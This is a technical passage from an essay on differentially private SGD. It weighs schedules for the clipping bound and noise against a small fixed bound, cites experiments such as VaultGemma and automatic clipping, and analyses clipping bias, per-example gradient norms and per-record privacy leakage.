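Du and colleagues distrust their own result for a related reason. It assumes that one curvature limit, Q, applies throughout training, whereas a neural network usually passes through regions of different curvature. When they give each step its own limit Q_t, the best noise standard deviation becomes proportional to

√C_t / Q_t^(1/4).

(In the main text of their paper, the curvature factor multiplies instead of dividing, but the appendix derives it as above.) Noise does more damage at steps where the loss curves sharply, so those steps should get less of it. If C fell to a quarter while the curvature rose sixteenfold, the two effects on σ would cancel and a constant σ would be best. If the curvature rose more than that, a falling σ would be best. Nobody knows the curvature before training, so Du and colleagues recommend choosing a schedule mainly by how well it performs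 in experiments.

They say the best sequence of C_t likewise depends on how gradient lengths are distributed at each step, which a trainer can't know in advance. As a practical guide, they suggest keeping the share of gradients that are clipped roughly constant, which means lowering C_t if gradients shrink.

### Later schedules

Zhu and colleagues adopt the two exponential formulas and the composition formula for networks of computers without a central server. They also test a version that only lowers C and a version that only increases μ. In their experiments, as in those of Du and colleagues, lowering C usually helped more than increasing μ, and the combination did best. These results are evidence against using average noise variance as a guide, because the combination scores badly on that measure.

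Zhu and colleagues' theory is less decisive. They prove a convergence bound for exponentially decaying schedules. Apart from the clipping bias, this bound shrinks at the same rate as bounds from earlier work on private training as the dataset or the privacy budget grows, so the schedule can change only the constants.

In *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, Huang and Xie (2025) propose a schedule that uses more of the privacy budget early in training. They train on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes, one of which dominates. They noticed that accuracy on the rare classes rises fastest at the start of training, and they worried that heavy early noise would leave the model stuck in a poor solution. They therefore divide training into a few stages, each longer than the last, and lower C and raise σ at each new stage.

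In Huang and Xie's three-stage tests, accuracy was highest when σ rose by 25% per stage. This would match the √C_t rule exactly if C fell by 36% per stage, though they argue from training curves, not from that result. Their reasoning also conflicts with the view that early steps can best tolerate noise. On an unbalanced dataset, the model may learn things in the early steps that it couldn't recover later if it missed them.

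*PAC-DP* (2026) uses a simpler schedule for federated learning. It keeps C fixed for the first 60% of rounds, to avoid clipping large early gradients, and then lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. With C₀ = 4 and 10,000 steps, C would stay at 4 until step 6,000, reach 2.2 at step 8,000 and end near 0.4. At constant σ, the noise variance would be 24% lower than with a fixed C when averaged over the run, and 99% lower at the last step.

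The starting value of C comes from simulations on public or synthetic data. A server trains models at various combinations of ε and C, finds the best C for each ε, and fits a quadratic curve that gives each client a clipping bound suited to its own privacy budget. *PAC-DP* tracks privacy by adding up the Rényi privacy loss from each round, with a separate noise multiplier for each, so it does not rely on the central limit approximation. However, its convergence theorems use the largest C over the whole run. They give the same convergence guarantee with or without the late decay, so the evidence for the decay is experimental.

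All of these schedules add settings to tune, and tuning them on private data increases the privacy loss. Yu and colleagues point out that training a model with each of k candidate schedules and keeping the best can multiply the total privacy loss by k. Du and colleagues searched eight values of ρ_c and eight of ρ_μ, for a total of 64 combinations. In the running example, multiplying the zCDP privacy loss by 64 would raise ε from 1.16 to about 10.8. Constant settings also need tuning, but there are fewer combinations to try.

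Yu and colleagues suggest a method that uses less of the privacy budget. The trainer splits the data into k + 1 parts and trains a model with each of the k candidate schedules on a separate part. The trainer then counts each model's errors on the remaining part and picks a schedule at random, strongly favoring those whose models made few errors. The drawback is that each model trains on only a small share of the data. *PAC-DP* avoids this problem by using the same plateau and final value for every dataset and model.

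### Support in current software

Opacus can vary its privacy settings during training, but the example in its *intro to advanced features* sets up private training with a single clipping bound and a single noise multiplier, both 1.0. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to adjusting the noise increase parameter for each round*, jeff20210616 asked how to change the noise coefficient automatically, and someone replied that every version above 1.0 supports this through a scheduler. According to Opacus' *dp optimizer*, users can also attach a function to the optimizer, most commonly for privacy accounting. This function receives the optimizer, so it can record the σ of each step.

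With the JAX tools, users have to do more of the work themselves. The JAX Privacy example calibrates one noise multiplier for all updates. The newer code in *Source code for jax_privacy.clipping* attaches a sensitivity to each clipped function, so someone writing a custom training loop can build a new clipped function whenever C changes and scale the noise to match. The DP-SGD optimizer in Optax, a JAX optimization library, accepts a number or a schedule for the learning rate, but the documented types for the clipping bound and the noise multiplier don't include schedules.

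A schedule that changes only C is easier to add by hand, because the σ calibrated for constant settings remains correct. The noise standard deviation must still rise and fall in proportion to C. If a cyclic schedule raises C and the code leaves the noise standard deviation unchanged, σ falls and the true privacy loss can exceed the reported ε.

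## The argument for a small fixed bound and constant noise

A trainer who needs a schedule to lower C late in training may have set C too high at the start. In the running example, gradients shrink to a length of 0.5 while C stays at 4, so DP-SGD adds eight times the noise it needs in those steps. If C were 0.1 from the start, DP-SGD would still clip all of those gradients, and each example would contribute a vector of length exactly 0.1. That is also the largest contribution the noise has to mask, so DP-SGD would add no more noise than it needs.

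Defenders of constant settings can therefore accept that gradients shrink. They only need most gradients to stay longer than C until training ends.

### What C does when every gradient is longer

Suppose that every per-example gradient is longer than C. Clipping then replaces gᵢ with C·uᵢ, where uᵢ is the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as gᵢ. One step of DP-SGD becomes

θ_new = θ − (ηC/B) · ( Σᵢ uᵢ + σz ),

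where z has an independent standard normal draw for each parameter. C multiplies the gradients and the noise alike, so it cancels from the noise-to-gradient ratio, which is

√d · σ / ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖.

In the running example with 10,000 parameters, the numerator of this fraction is 600. If all 600 gradients in a batch pointed the same way, the ratio would be 1. If their directions varied enough that the average of the unit vectors had length 0.1, the ratio would be 10. The ratio can therefore still rise late in training, but only because the gradients increasingly cancel, which changing C can't prevent.

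Suppose that in the late steps every gradient has length 0.5 and the unit vectors average to a vector of length 0.5. With C = 4, the noise-to-gradient ratio is 16. The critics' remedy, a schedule that lowers C to 0.5 for these steps, reduces the ratio to 2. A fixed C of 0.1 also gives a ratio of 2, without a schedule.

In plain DP-SGD, a small bound need not slow early training, because C now affects the update only through its product with the learning rate η. A higher η can therefore make up for a lower C. If the early gradients are all longer than 4, lowering C from 4 to 0.1 and multiplying η by 40 keeps the early steps the same. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive an optimal learning rate for DP-SGD that is proportional to ε/C when privacy noise dominates, so halving C also doubles the optimal η in their analysis.

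With optimizers like Adam, which divide each coordinate of the update by a running measure of its recent size, even that adjustment is unnecessary. Bu and colleagues show why with AdaGrad, a simpler relative of Adam. Write ĝ for the bracket in the update above. AdaGrad divides each step by the root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, and C appears in both places:

η · Cĝ / √(C² Σ ĝ²) = η · ĝ / √(Σ ĝ²).

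They prove the same for Adam and several other optimizers, if the trainer rescales ordinary weight decay to match. The result holds exactly when every gradient is scaled to the same length, and approximately for ordinary clipping with a small C.

Adam divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, which covers roughly the last thousand steps at its usual settings. If C falls from 4 to 2 over 10,000 steps and every gradient's norm stays above C, this measure falls almost as fast as C does, so the schedule changes the size of each update by at most a tenth.

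If no gradient reaches C, lowering C and lowering η are no longer equivalent. In the noise-floor calculation for the running example, the expected decrease in loss was 0.015 per step for an average gradient of length 1. Halving η raises this to 0.029, because the loss added by the noise falls faster than the gain. Halving C instead raises it to 0.075.

The same contrast appears in the convergence theorem of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, which treats the two extremes separately. For plain DP-SGD, counting only the privacy noise, their formulas imply:

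| Per-example gradients | Change | Speed of progress | Excess loss where progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shorter than C | Halve C | Unchanged | One quarter |
| All shorter than C | Halve η | Half | Half |
| All longer than C | Halve C | Half | Half |
| All longer than C | Halve η | Half | Half |

If all gradients exceed C, lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of noise late in training without weakening the privacy guarantee, and lowering C instead has no advantage. Lowering C is the better choice once the gradients have fallen below it.

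These arguments support a fixed C more strongly than they support a constant σ. The noise multiplier is still inside the bracket, so lowering it late in training would improve the ratio in those steps, though earlier steps would need more noise to keep the total privacy loss the same. The best theoretical support for constant σ comes from Du and colleagues, even though they favour schedules. Their √C rule implies constant noise when C is constant, but it weights early and late steps equally, which is debatable.

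### Automatic clipping

If C hardly matters once it is small, a trainer might as well remove it. Bu and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name automatic clipping. Their method replaces each gradient with

gᵢ / (‖gᵢ‖ + γ),

where γ is a small constant, 0.01 by default. The result is always shorter than 1, so noise with standard deviation σ on each coordinate gives the same guarantee as before. A gradient of length 4 becomes a vector of length 0.998, and a gradient of length 0.5 becomes one of length 0.98. The contribution drops to half of the limit only when the gradient's length has fallen to 0.01. Below that, the critics' complaint applies again, since the noise stays at σ while the contributions keep shrinking.

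The idea came from a pattern in published results. The best private runs on large models often used a very small C. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions from tables of data, with C = 0.1, and Bu and colleagues found that DP-SGD's clipping step shortened 100% of the per-example gradients at every iteration. (In text classification the share was only about 20% to 60%, so a small C doesn't guarantee that the argument applies.)

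They also cite a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy fell from 45% to 31% when C doubled and to 0.1% when C quadrupled. This is probably weak evidence that excess noise is harmful, because if most gradients exceed C, doubling C at the same learning rate η also doubles every step, and training can fail when the steps are too long. Bu and colleagues point to a similar collapse in runs with no noise. They also find a diagonal band of good results when they plot accuracy against C and η, which is the pattern expected if only the product of C and η mattered. The ImageNet figures are better evidence for the link between C and the learning rate than for any particular value of C.

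In its developers' own tests, automatic clipping did about as well as ordinary clipping with a tuned bound. On eight image tasks it was ahead by 0.06 to 0.42 percentage points. With the language model RoBERTa-base at ε = 3, it gained 0.8 points on the MNLI benchmark and lost 0.5 on QNLI. The larger benefit is easier tuning. The trainer searches over only the learning rate η instead of pairs of η and C, which they estimate reduces the computation for the search fivefold. None of these comparisons included a schedule for C, so we can't tell from them whether a good schedule would beat both.

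### Better accuracy with C = 1 throughout

De and colleagues reached a similar position from the practical side, also in 2022. They divide the clipped gradients and the noise by C, so that the update becomes

θ_new = θ − η · ( (1/B) Σᵢ clip(gᵢ)/C + (σ/B) z ).

In this form the noise no longer depends on C, and once C is below the shortest gradient, lowering it further changes neither the bias nor the noise-to-gradient ratio. They note that earlier experiments found that a wide range of small bounds was nearly optimal if the learning rate was scaled to match, and infer that reducing the effect of noise may matter more than reducing clipping bias.

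They then fixed C = 1 in every experiment and changed other parts of training. Their main test was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A 40-layer network started at 50.8% validation accuracy at ε = 8. Changing how the network normalizes its internal signals raised this to 66.3%, and increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised it to 70.0%. A further adjustment to the network's weights brought accuracy to 71.2%, and averaging each example's gradient over 16 altered copies of the image before clipping raised it to 78.4%. Averaging the model's parameters over recent steps brought it to 79.7%.

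The network reached 81.4% accuracy on the official test set with batches of 16,384 and 32 copies of each image. The best earlier result without extra data was 71.7%, at a slightly stricter ε of 7.5.

Parameter averaging reduces the effect of noise added late in training, because the random displacements in successive models partly cancel. The privacy guarantee already covers every intermediate model, so averaging them uses no extra privacy budget. Averaging may explain why De and colleagues saw no benefit from lowering the learning rate during training, which is another natural way to suppress late noise.

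At a fixed number of steps, larger batches hardly reduce the noise on the average gradient, so the gain from them needs more explanation. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, point out that with a fixed number of passes over the data, larger batches mean fewer steps, which require less noise.

De and colleagues raised validation accuracy by nearly 30 points with C and σ held constant, which shows that there are better changes to try first than a schedule. But they didn't run the same network with a falling C, so a schedule might still have helped.

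### Large private runs in 2025 and 2026

Those results are now four years old, and private training has moved on to much larger models. The treatment of C has changed little.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, used Adam to train language models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They used C = 1.0 throughout, with the division by C that De and colleagues had introduced, and checked that clipping affected most per-example gradients. They scheduled the learning rate, which fell tenfold over 128,000 steps. They describe each run by its noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is the natural measure of a run's noise once C has dropped out. When C is 1, this ratio equals the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient.

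Google used this work to plan VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. When it was released in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a single noise multiplier of about 0.614 for 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of text. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The paper's table of training settings doesn't list the clipping bound C, though the researchers chose the learning rate by fitting a curve to seven runs at every combination of model size and noise-batch ratio in their planning experiments.

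With these settings, the noise on the average gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.0000012C per coordinate. Over a billion parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C, compared with 1C in the running example. It is still at least 27 times as long as the typical error from sampling a batch, which can't exceed C/√B. This fits the remark by Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, that privacy noise is much greater than the randomness from sampling the data.

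There is also a good reason not to lower σ late in a run like this one. In the composition formula from Du and colleagues, the privacy budget a step uses is proportional to exp(1/σ²) − 1, which rises very steeply when σ is below 1. Cutting σ by 20% for one step would multiply that step's use of the budget by about 1.6 in the running example and by about 4.7 at VaultGemma's settings. The formula approximates the total ε poorly at such a small σ, so these figures are rough, but lowering σ is clearly a much worse trade here than in the running example.

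VaultGemma is a success for private training, but it performs well below non-private models. It scores 39.1 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 11.2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scores 61.0 and 39.8. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma's general ability to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also finds a gap in factual accuracy, with average scores for generated text on scientific topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. The two models differ in more than privacy, and nobody has shown how much of either gap, if any, comes from keeping the noise constant.

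Fine-tuning provides a more extreme case. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) adapts a four-billion-parameter model to summarize conversations, using Adam and a fixed C of 0.001 at ε = 4. The private model scores 0.487 for word overlap with the reference summaries, compared with 0.512 after non-private fine-tuning and 0.341 before fine-tuning. The run has only about 43 updates, so a problem that builds up late in training would have little time to appear.

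The newest work mostly changes the optimizer. Gaponov and colleagues study a private version of Muon, which uses the direction of each weight matrix's accumulated gradient and ignores its length. They keep the clipping bound C and the noise level σ constant, and find that the best batch size is ten to a hundred times larger than in non-private training and that the best optimizer depends on the batch size.

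So leading practice is to keep C and σ constant. That is weaker evidence for constant values than it sounds, because these teams compared batch sizes, learning rates and optimizers but didn't report comparing constant values with a schedule for C or σ.

### What a small bound costs

The argument so far has left out clipping bias, which can make training with a small bound settle in the wrong place.

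*On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) shows this with a model that has one parameter, x. Here is a version with a fixed bound. Suppose 60% of the examples have the loss ½(x + 10)² and 40% have the loss ½x². Their gradients are x + 10 and x. The average loss is lowest at x = −6, where 60% of the gradients are 4 and 40% are −6, so they average to zero.

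With C = 1, clipping turns these gradients into 1 and −1. Their average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training moves x away from the best value. It stops at x = −9.33, where the larger group's gradient has shrunk to 0.67 and balances the smaller group's clipped gradients. With C = 0.1, it stops at −9.93, almost exactly the best value for the larger group alone. Removing all the noise or lowering the learning rate wouldn't help.

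If the two groups were the same size, their clipped gradients of 1 and −1 would cancel everywhere between x = −9 and x = −1, although the true gradient is as large as 4 at either end of that range. Only noise and random sampling would move the model. Bu and colleagues call such a range a lazy region and show one in logistic regression, a simple classifier, where the gradients from two classes cancel over an interval of parameter values.

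Automatic clipping includes a constant γ so that longer gradients keep a slightly greater length after clipping. The convergence proof shows that the true gradient can shrink to zero during training if γ is above zero, whereas without γ the bound on the gradient never falls below the typical spread of the per-example gradients. The proof assumes that gradients are distributed symmetrically around their average, which is not true in the 60/40 example.

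Without symmetry, theory for a fixed bound promises convergence only to a neighbourhood of a solution. Let v be the typical distance between a per-example gradient and the average gradient. Shulgin and Richtárik quote a 2023 result by Koloskova and colleagues in which the squared length of the average gradient has a leftover term proportional to

min(v², v⁴/C²).

No learning rate removes this term. If v = 2, the term is 1 at C = 4, rises to 4 at C = 2, and stays at 4 for any smaller C, which matches De and colleagues' observation that the bias levels off. A schedule that ends with a small C has the same term, unless v has fallen too. In theory, removing it requires raising C as the planned number of steps grows. This adds privacy noise and is the opposite of what the critics of constant noise recommend.

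*Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) analyses that trade-off for any fixed C, even when a few extreme gradients make the variance infinite. For such data, it guarantees faster convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution than earlier work guaranteed to an exact solution. In the convex case, where the loss has no separate valleys, the part of the neighbourhood due to clipping shrinks as C rises, but the part due to privacy noise grows in proportion to C.

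Their best value of C depends on which range you search. Among large bounds it is at least four times the greatest length that the average gradient could have at the start of training. Among small bounds the best value falls as the number of parameters grows or ε shrinks. So the theory doesn't single out a small bound, although it does suggest why large private models might favour one. (The analysis assumes one example per step, far from the half-million in VaultGemma's batches.)

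Gaponov and colleagues offer the most encouraging result for defenders. They prove that the average clipped gradient equals a shortened copy of the true gradient plus an error. The shortening doesn't affect Muon's update, so only the error matters. Relative to the shortened copy, the error is at most 16 · min(v, v²/C), however long the gradients are. They also prove convergence to a neighbourhood, but that theorem has the further condition that the noise is small, which none of their runs with Muon met.

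In their result, how far clipping can turn the update away from the right direction depends on the error divided by the length of the true average gradient. Early in training, that gradient is long, so the error hardly matters. Later the average gradient shrinks, while individual gradients may remain as spread out as before. A small bound would then do the most harm late in training, which is also when surplus noise under a large bound does the most harm.

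Larger batches reduce the sampling error and, in practice, the privacy noise, but Shulgin and Richtárik note that they don't change the clipping bias. As batches grow, the bias therefore accounts for more of the remaining error, and it becomes harder to justify a very small C by arguing that noise is the bigger problem.

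## Whether gradient norms fall below the bound

DP-SGD must compute the length, or norm, of each per-example gradient before clipping it, so anyone who runs the algorithm could check whether the critics are right about that run. If most norms are far below C late in training, much of the noise is unnecessary, but if most are above C, a schedule that lowers C would help little.

Published papers rarely report per-example norms from private runs, and some plot a different quantity under the name "gradient norm".

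### Three quantities with one name

"Gradient" can mean the average over the whole dataset (the full gradient), the average over one batch, or the gradient of a single example. Suppose a model has one parameter, x. Half of its 60,000 training examples have the loss ½(x − 10)² and the other half have ½(x + 10)². Their gradients are x − 10 and x + 10, so the full gradient is x, and ordinary training moves x towards 0.

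| Norm | At x = 8 | At x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 8 | 0 |
| Average of a batch of 600 (typical value) | 8 | 0.4 |
| Per-example gradients, first and second half | 2 and 18 | 10 and 10 |

The full gradient vanishes because the gradients of the two halves cancel. The mean per-example norm is 10 at both points, and half of the examples have gradients five times as long at x = 0 as at x = 8. With C = 4, DP-SGD would clip half of the examples at x = 8 and all of them at x = 0. But a plot of the batch-average gradient's norm would end at a tenth of C, and someone looking at it might conclude that C was ten times too large.

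More generally, if v is the root-mean-square distance between a per-example gradient and the full gradient, then

mean of ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖∇L‖² + v².

For a batch average, the second term is only about v²/B. Training pushes ‖∇L‖ towards zero, but v falls only if the per-example gradients become more alike. Shulgin and Richtárik note that per-example norms may therefore never approach zero. They also quote a bound that shows how a small v would support the critics. Once the full gradient has vanished, at least a fraction p of the per-example norms are at most v/√(1 − p). For example, if v is below about 1.26, at least 90% of them are below 4.

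A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a small v, because each example's gradient is close to zero. Large networks trained without privacy often fit their data this well. A classifier that still makes mistakes on training examples can't have a small v, at least with the usual cross-entropy loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to the classifier's output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. For a misclassified example, this vector has length at least √½, or about 0.71. If the last layer has an adjustable offset for each class, the per-example gradient contains this vector, so its norm is also at least 0.71. Including the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights multiplies this minimum by √(1 + ‖h‖²), where h is the input to that layer. If h has length 6, the minimum is 4.3, so DP-SGD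 with C = 4 would clip the gradient of every misclassified example.

Differential privacy itself makes a perfect fit less likely. Suppose that one image has the wrong label, and that models trained without this image give it that label in 1% of runs. At ε = 0.823, models trained with the image can give it that label in at most about 2.3% of runs. In all the others, the image counts as misclassified and its gradient stays long. (At ε = 8 the guarantee allows any percentage, so this argument only works for strict budgets.)

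### What researchers have measured

The clearest falling curves come from Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DC-SGD*, who propose adapting C to the gradients during training. Here is how their measurement compares with others:

| Source | Quantity | Clipping and noise | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (DC-SGD) | Average norm over 2,000 random examples | Neither | Falls |
| Zhu and colleagues | Stochastic gradient norm at each of four nodes | Not stated | Falls below C |
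| Du and colleagues | Average norm per coordinate | Both | Rises for a period |
| Shulgin and Richtárik | Quantiles of client update norms | Clipping only | Rises on some tasks, falls on others |
| Bu and colleagues | Share of per-example gradients clipped | Both | 20–60% on average in text classification |

The DC-SGD curves, which are for ResNet-18 under ordinary SGD, show that the network's gradients shrink when nothing stops it from fitting the data. When Wei and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and a fixed C, it reached only about 54% test accuracy at ε = 8. Private models usually do about as well on their training data as on test data, so this one probably misclassified nearly half of its training images. The gradients for those images can't have vanished, although some may have been shorter than C.

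Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and their plot is the only one of these with a line for C that the norms cross. But they don't specify in the caption whether the run included clipping or noise. The run used four nodes, while their main experiments used 20.

It's also unclear how many examples went into each gradient. In their algorithm, every node draws one example per step, which would make the plotted norms per-example norms. But their main training curves cover only a few thousand steps. With 20 nodes drawing one image each, 3,500 steps would be about 1.4 passes over CIFAR-10, and it would be surprising if ResNet-18 reached their non-private accuracy of 82% that quickly. It seems more likely that each node averaged gradients over a batch. The norm of the average could then fall below C even if most per-example norms stayed above it.

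Du and colleagues measured gradients while privately training a small convolutional network on MNIST for 5,000 steps at ε = 0.4, with batches of about 250 and a starting bound of 1.5. The norm rose for a period under DP-SGD, as it did on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Ordinary SGD showed no such rise. They plot an average per coordinate, so the curve can't be compared directly with C, and they do not make clear whether they averaged over examples before or after taking the norm.

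The rise conflicts with their assumption that gradients shrink. The norm was stable under their falling schedule, which clips more and ends with less noise, so the noise was probably at least part of the cause of the rise. This supports their claim that constant noise destabilizes training, but it weakens the premise that constant noise leaves gradients far below C.

One possible mechanism is that the noise makes the weights larger. In directions where the loss is flat, nothing pulls the parameters back, so the noise moves each one by about

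ησC√T/B

over T steps. By Du and colleagues' privacy formula, σ is about 2.6 in the MNIST run. With their learning rate of 0.15, the formula gives a movement of about 0.17 per parameter. The weights of a layer with 400 inputs typically start at around 0.05, so this is a large change. The gradient for one layer contains the weights of later layers as factors, and larger weights therefore tend to mean longer gradients.

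Shulgin and Richtárik reproduce curves of client update norms for six federated learning tasks from a 2021 paper by Andrew and colleagues. Each curve shows one quantile, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which is more informative than an average. On some tasks the norms increased during training, which is a good reason to doubt that one decaying schedule would suit every task. A client update combines a client's local training into one vector, and the algorithm clips this vector when federated learning protects whole clients. We can therefore learn little about single examples from these curves, and the runs had no privacy noise.

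### What clipped fractions add

The share of per-example gradients that DP-SGD clips is the share whose norms exceed C. Bu and colleagues report that 20% to 60% of gradients are clipped in text classification, averaged over three tasks (QQP, QNLI and MNLI). They say that the best published private results on these tasks used C = 0.1. If they counted clipped gradients at that bound, 40% to 80% of the gradients had norms of 0.1 or less.

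An average over a whole run can't show a trend, though. If DP-SGD clipped 80% of gradients at the beginning and none at the end, the average could be 40%, the same as if it had clipped 40% throughout. The critics' argument depends on which of these happens.

The GPT-2 result is more decisive because the share was 100% at every iteration. Clipping also affected most gradients in McKenna and colleagues' language models. The task may explain some of the difference. A classifier can assign almost all the probability to the right label on an easy example, which makes that example's gradient nearly zero. A language model usually can't do this for the next word, because several words would fit.

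Bu and colleagues give another reason to expect frequent clipping. Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so strong privacy favours short runs, which may end before the gradients become small.

### How noise can keep the gradients long

The critics assume that late in training the model has settled near a good solution, where every gradient is small. Noise can keep the model from settling there, depending on how large the noise is relative to C.

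The most favourable case for the critics is one in which every example has the same ideal parameters and a loss with curvature 1 in every direction. All the per-example gradients are then identical, so each settles at the noise floor, as their average does. In the running example with 10,000 parameters, the floor was 0.89, less than a quarter of C, so the critics would be right that lowering the bound would help. With a million parameters, the floor rises to 8.9, more than twice C. DP-SGD would then clip the gradients, and their true norm would be even larger than 8.9, because clipping limits how strongly each step pulls the model back toward the ideal parameters.

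The gradient length at the floor is proportional to C, so changing C doesn't change which side of C the gradients settle on. At a learning rate of 0.1, they settle above it if the noise vector is more than about 4.5 times as long as C. This complicates the critics' case, because noise does the most damage in large models with moderate batches, where it may also keep per-example gradients above the bound. Real networks have many nearly flat directions, where a displacement hardly changes the gradient, so it would probably take a longer noise vector to keep their gradients above the bound.

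*Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (Hussain and Fang, 2025) provides some experimental evidence. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for up to 5,000 steps, using every image at every step, with C = 3 and ε = 16, 32 or 64. If they set the noise for all 5,000 steps, σ was about 24 at ε = 16. The network has about 657,000 parameters, so the noise vector on the average gradient would have had a length of about 12, about four times C. They left out smaller values of ε because convergence was too slow for their computing resources.

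They measured sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. In ordinary full-batch training, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there. Under DP-SGD with strong noise, it usually stopped lower, although it reached or exceeded that level in some runs with high learning rates and weak privacy. Private training therefore tended to end in flatter regions than ordinary training. This does not necessarily support the critics, because gradients can still be long where curvature is low.

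Hussain and Fang suggest that private training slows convergence and may trap the optimizer in local minima. They also say that sharpness might have risen further with longer training, which could reconcile their results with earlier studies that found sharper solutions under differential privacy. On that reading, the low sharpness indicates that the model had made little progress in training. In a poor local minimum, the full gradient is close to zero because the per-example gradients cancel, but many examples still have a high loss and a large gradient. Hussain and Fang didn't report gradient norms, so their experiments make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

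### Measuring it in a given run

You can check a particular run by recording ‖gᵢ‖/C for many examples in the late steps, with clipping and noise switched on. The share of ratios above 1 is useful, but it doesn't show how short the other gradients are. If DP-SGD clips 40% of gradients, the other 60% could have norms of 0.9C or 0.01C. The average of min(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) covers both groups. It would be 0.125 if every gradient had norm 0.5 and C were 4. If the average is close to 1, DP-SGD is already clipping most gradients or leaving them just below the bound, and lowering C would have much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

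Recording these ratios takes almost no extra computation, but publishing them can leak information, because the guarantee for the trained model doesn't cover them. Suppose a developer publishes the final MNIST model and reports that 12,001 training gradients were longer than C. Someone who has the other 59,999 records can use the model to compute the gradients for those records. If 12,000 of them are longer than C, the last record's gradient must also be longer than C. An exact maximum can reveal even more, since a single unusual record may determine it. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the distribution of norms as private, and Du and colleagues point out that protecting gradient quantiles uses some of the privacy budget.

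A single measurement late in training can use very little of the privacy budget. Adding or removing one record changes the count of long gradients by at most 1. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 to that count would give the share a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points on 60,000 records. Under the zCDP formula, it would raise the total ε in the running example from 1.159 to 1.160. Research on public datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 doesn't need even this noise, so privacy doesn't explain why the papers that argue for falling bounds haven't published these ratios.

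## Whether the surplus noise buys any privacy

If a trainer measures those ratios and finds that most gradients are short, the critics would call most of the noise wasted, but the people whose records produce those gradients might want to keep it. In the running example, noise of 24 per coordinate hides contributions of up to 4, so the noise multiplier is 6. A record whose gradient has norm 0.4 moves the sum by only 0.4. The noise is 60 times that, so it hides this record as well as a multiplier of 60 would.

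If the trainer lowers C to 0.4 and keeps σ at 6, the noise falls to 2.4. The record's clipped gradient norm is still 0.4, so its effective multiplier (the noise divided by that norm) drops tenfold, from 60 to 6. The reported ε never included that extra margin and stays at 0.823, because the accountant works with C = 1 and the trainer scales the noise by C only afterwards, as *Lap2* (2026) notes.

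A record whose gradient has norm 4 or more has the same privacy protection at either bound, because its effective multiplier is 6 in both cases. The surplus noise only helps records with short gradients, which are already the least exposed.

### What the margin is worth over a whole run

The zCDP formula gives a rough figure for one record if its own effective multiplier replaces σ at each step. Suppose that the record's gradient has norm 4 or more early in training and norm 0.4 from some step onwards:

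| Steps with a short gradient | Record's ε, C = 4 throughout | Record's ε, C = 0.4 in those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Last 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| All 10,000 | 0.11 | 1.16 |

Cutting the noise in the last thousand steps adds very little to this record's privacy loss, because most of the loss happened earlier. The margin is large only for a record whose gradient is short for most of the run. A small fixed bound removes the margin from the first step onward, so losing the margin is a stronger objection to using C = 0.4 throughout than to cutting the noise late.

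The trainer could also provide this protection in a better way, by lowering C to 0.4 for the last 5,000 steps and leaving the noise at 24, which makes σ 60 in those steps. The short-gradient record would keep its ε of 0.82, and that would become the reported guarantee for every record. If few gradients exceed 0.4, the change hardly affects accuracy. So even a trainer who wants the extra privacy has little reason to keep a loose bound.

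### Bounding the leakage of one record

The table treats the record's gradient norms as known in advance, but they depend on the model, which depends on the noise and on all the other records. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to handle this dependence. Ordinary differential privacy compares training on any two neighbouring datasets. The paper's per-instance analysis fixes one dataset and one record, and bounds the difference between training with and without that record.

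They measure the difference with the Rényi divergence of order a,

D_a(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^a] / (a − 1).

This is the moments accountant's α(λ) divided by λ, with a = λ + 1. For one step of DP-SGD, their bound is

(1/(a − 1)) · ln Σⱼ (a choose j) · (1 − q)^(a−j) · q^j · exp((j² − j)s²/2),

where j runs from 0 to a, and s is the norm of the record's clipped gradient divided by σC. A gradient that reaches C has s = 1/σ, which gives the standard worst-case bound. At a = 8, the order in their experiments, the running example gives 1.13 × 10⁻⁵ for such a gradient and 1.11 × 10⁻⁷ for a gradient of norm 0.4. A gradient a tenth as long leaks about a hundredth as much by this measure.

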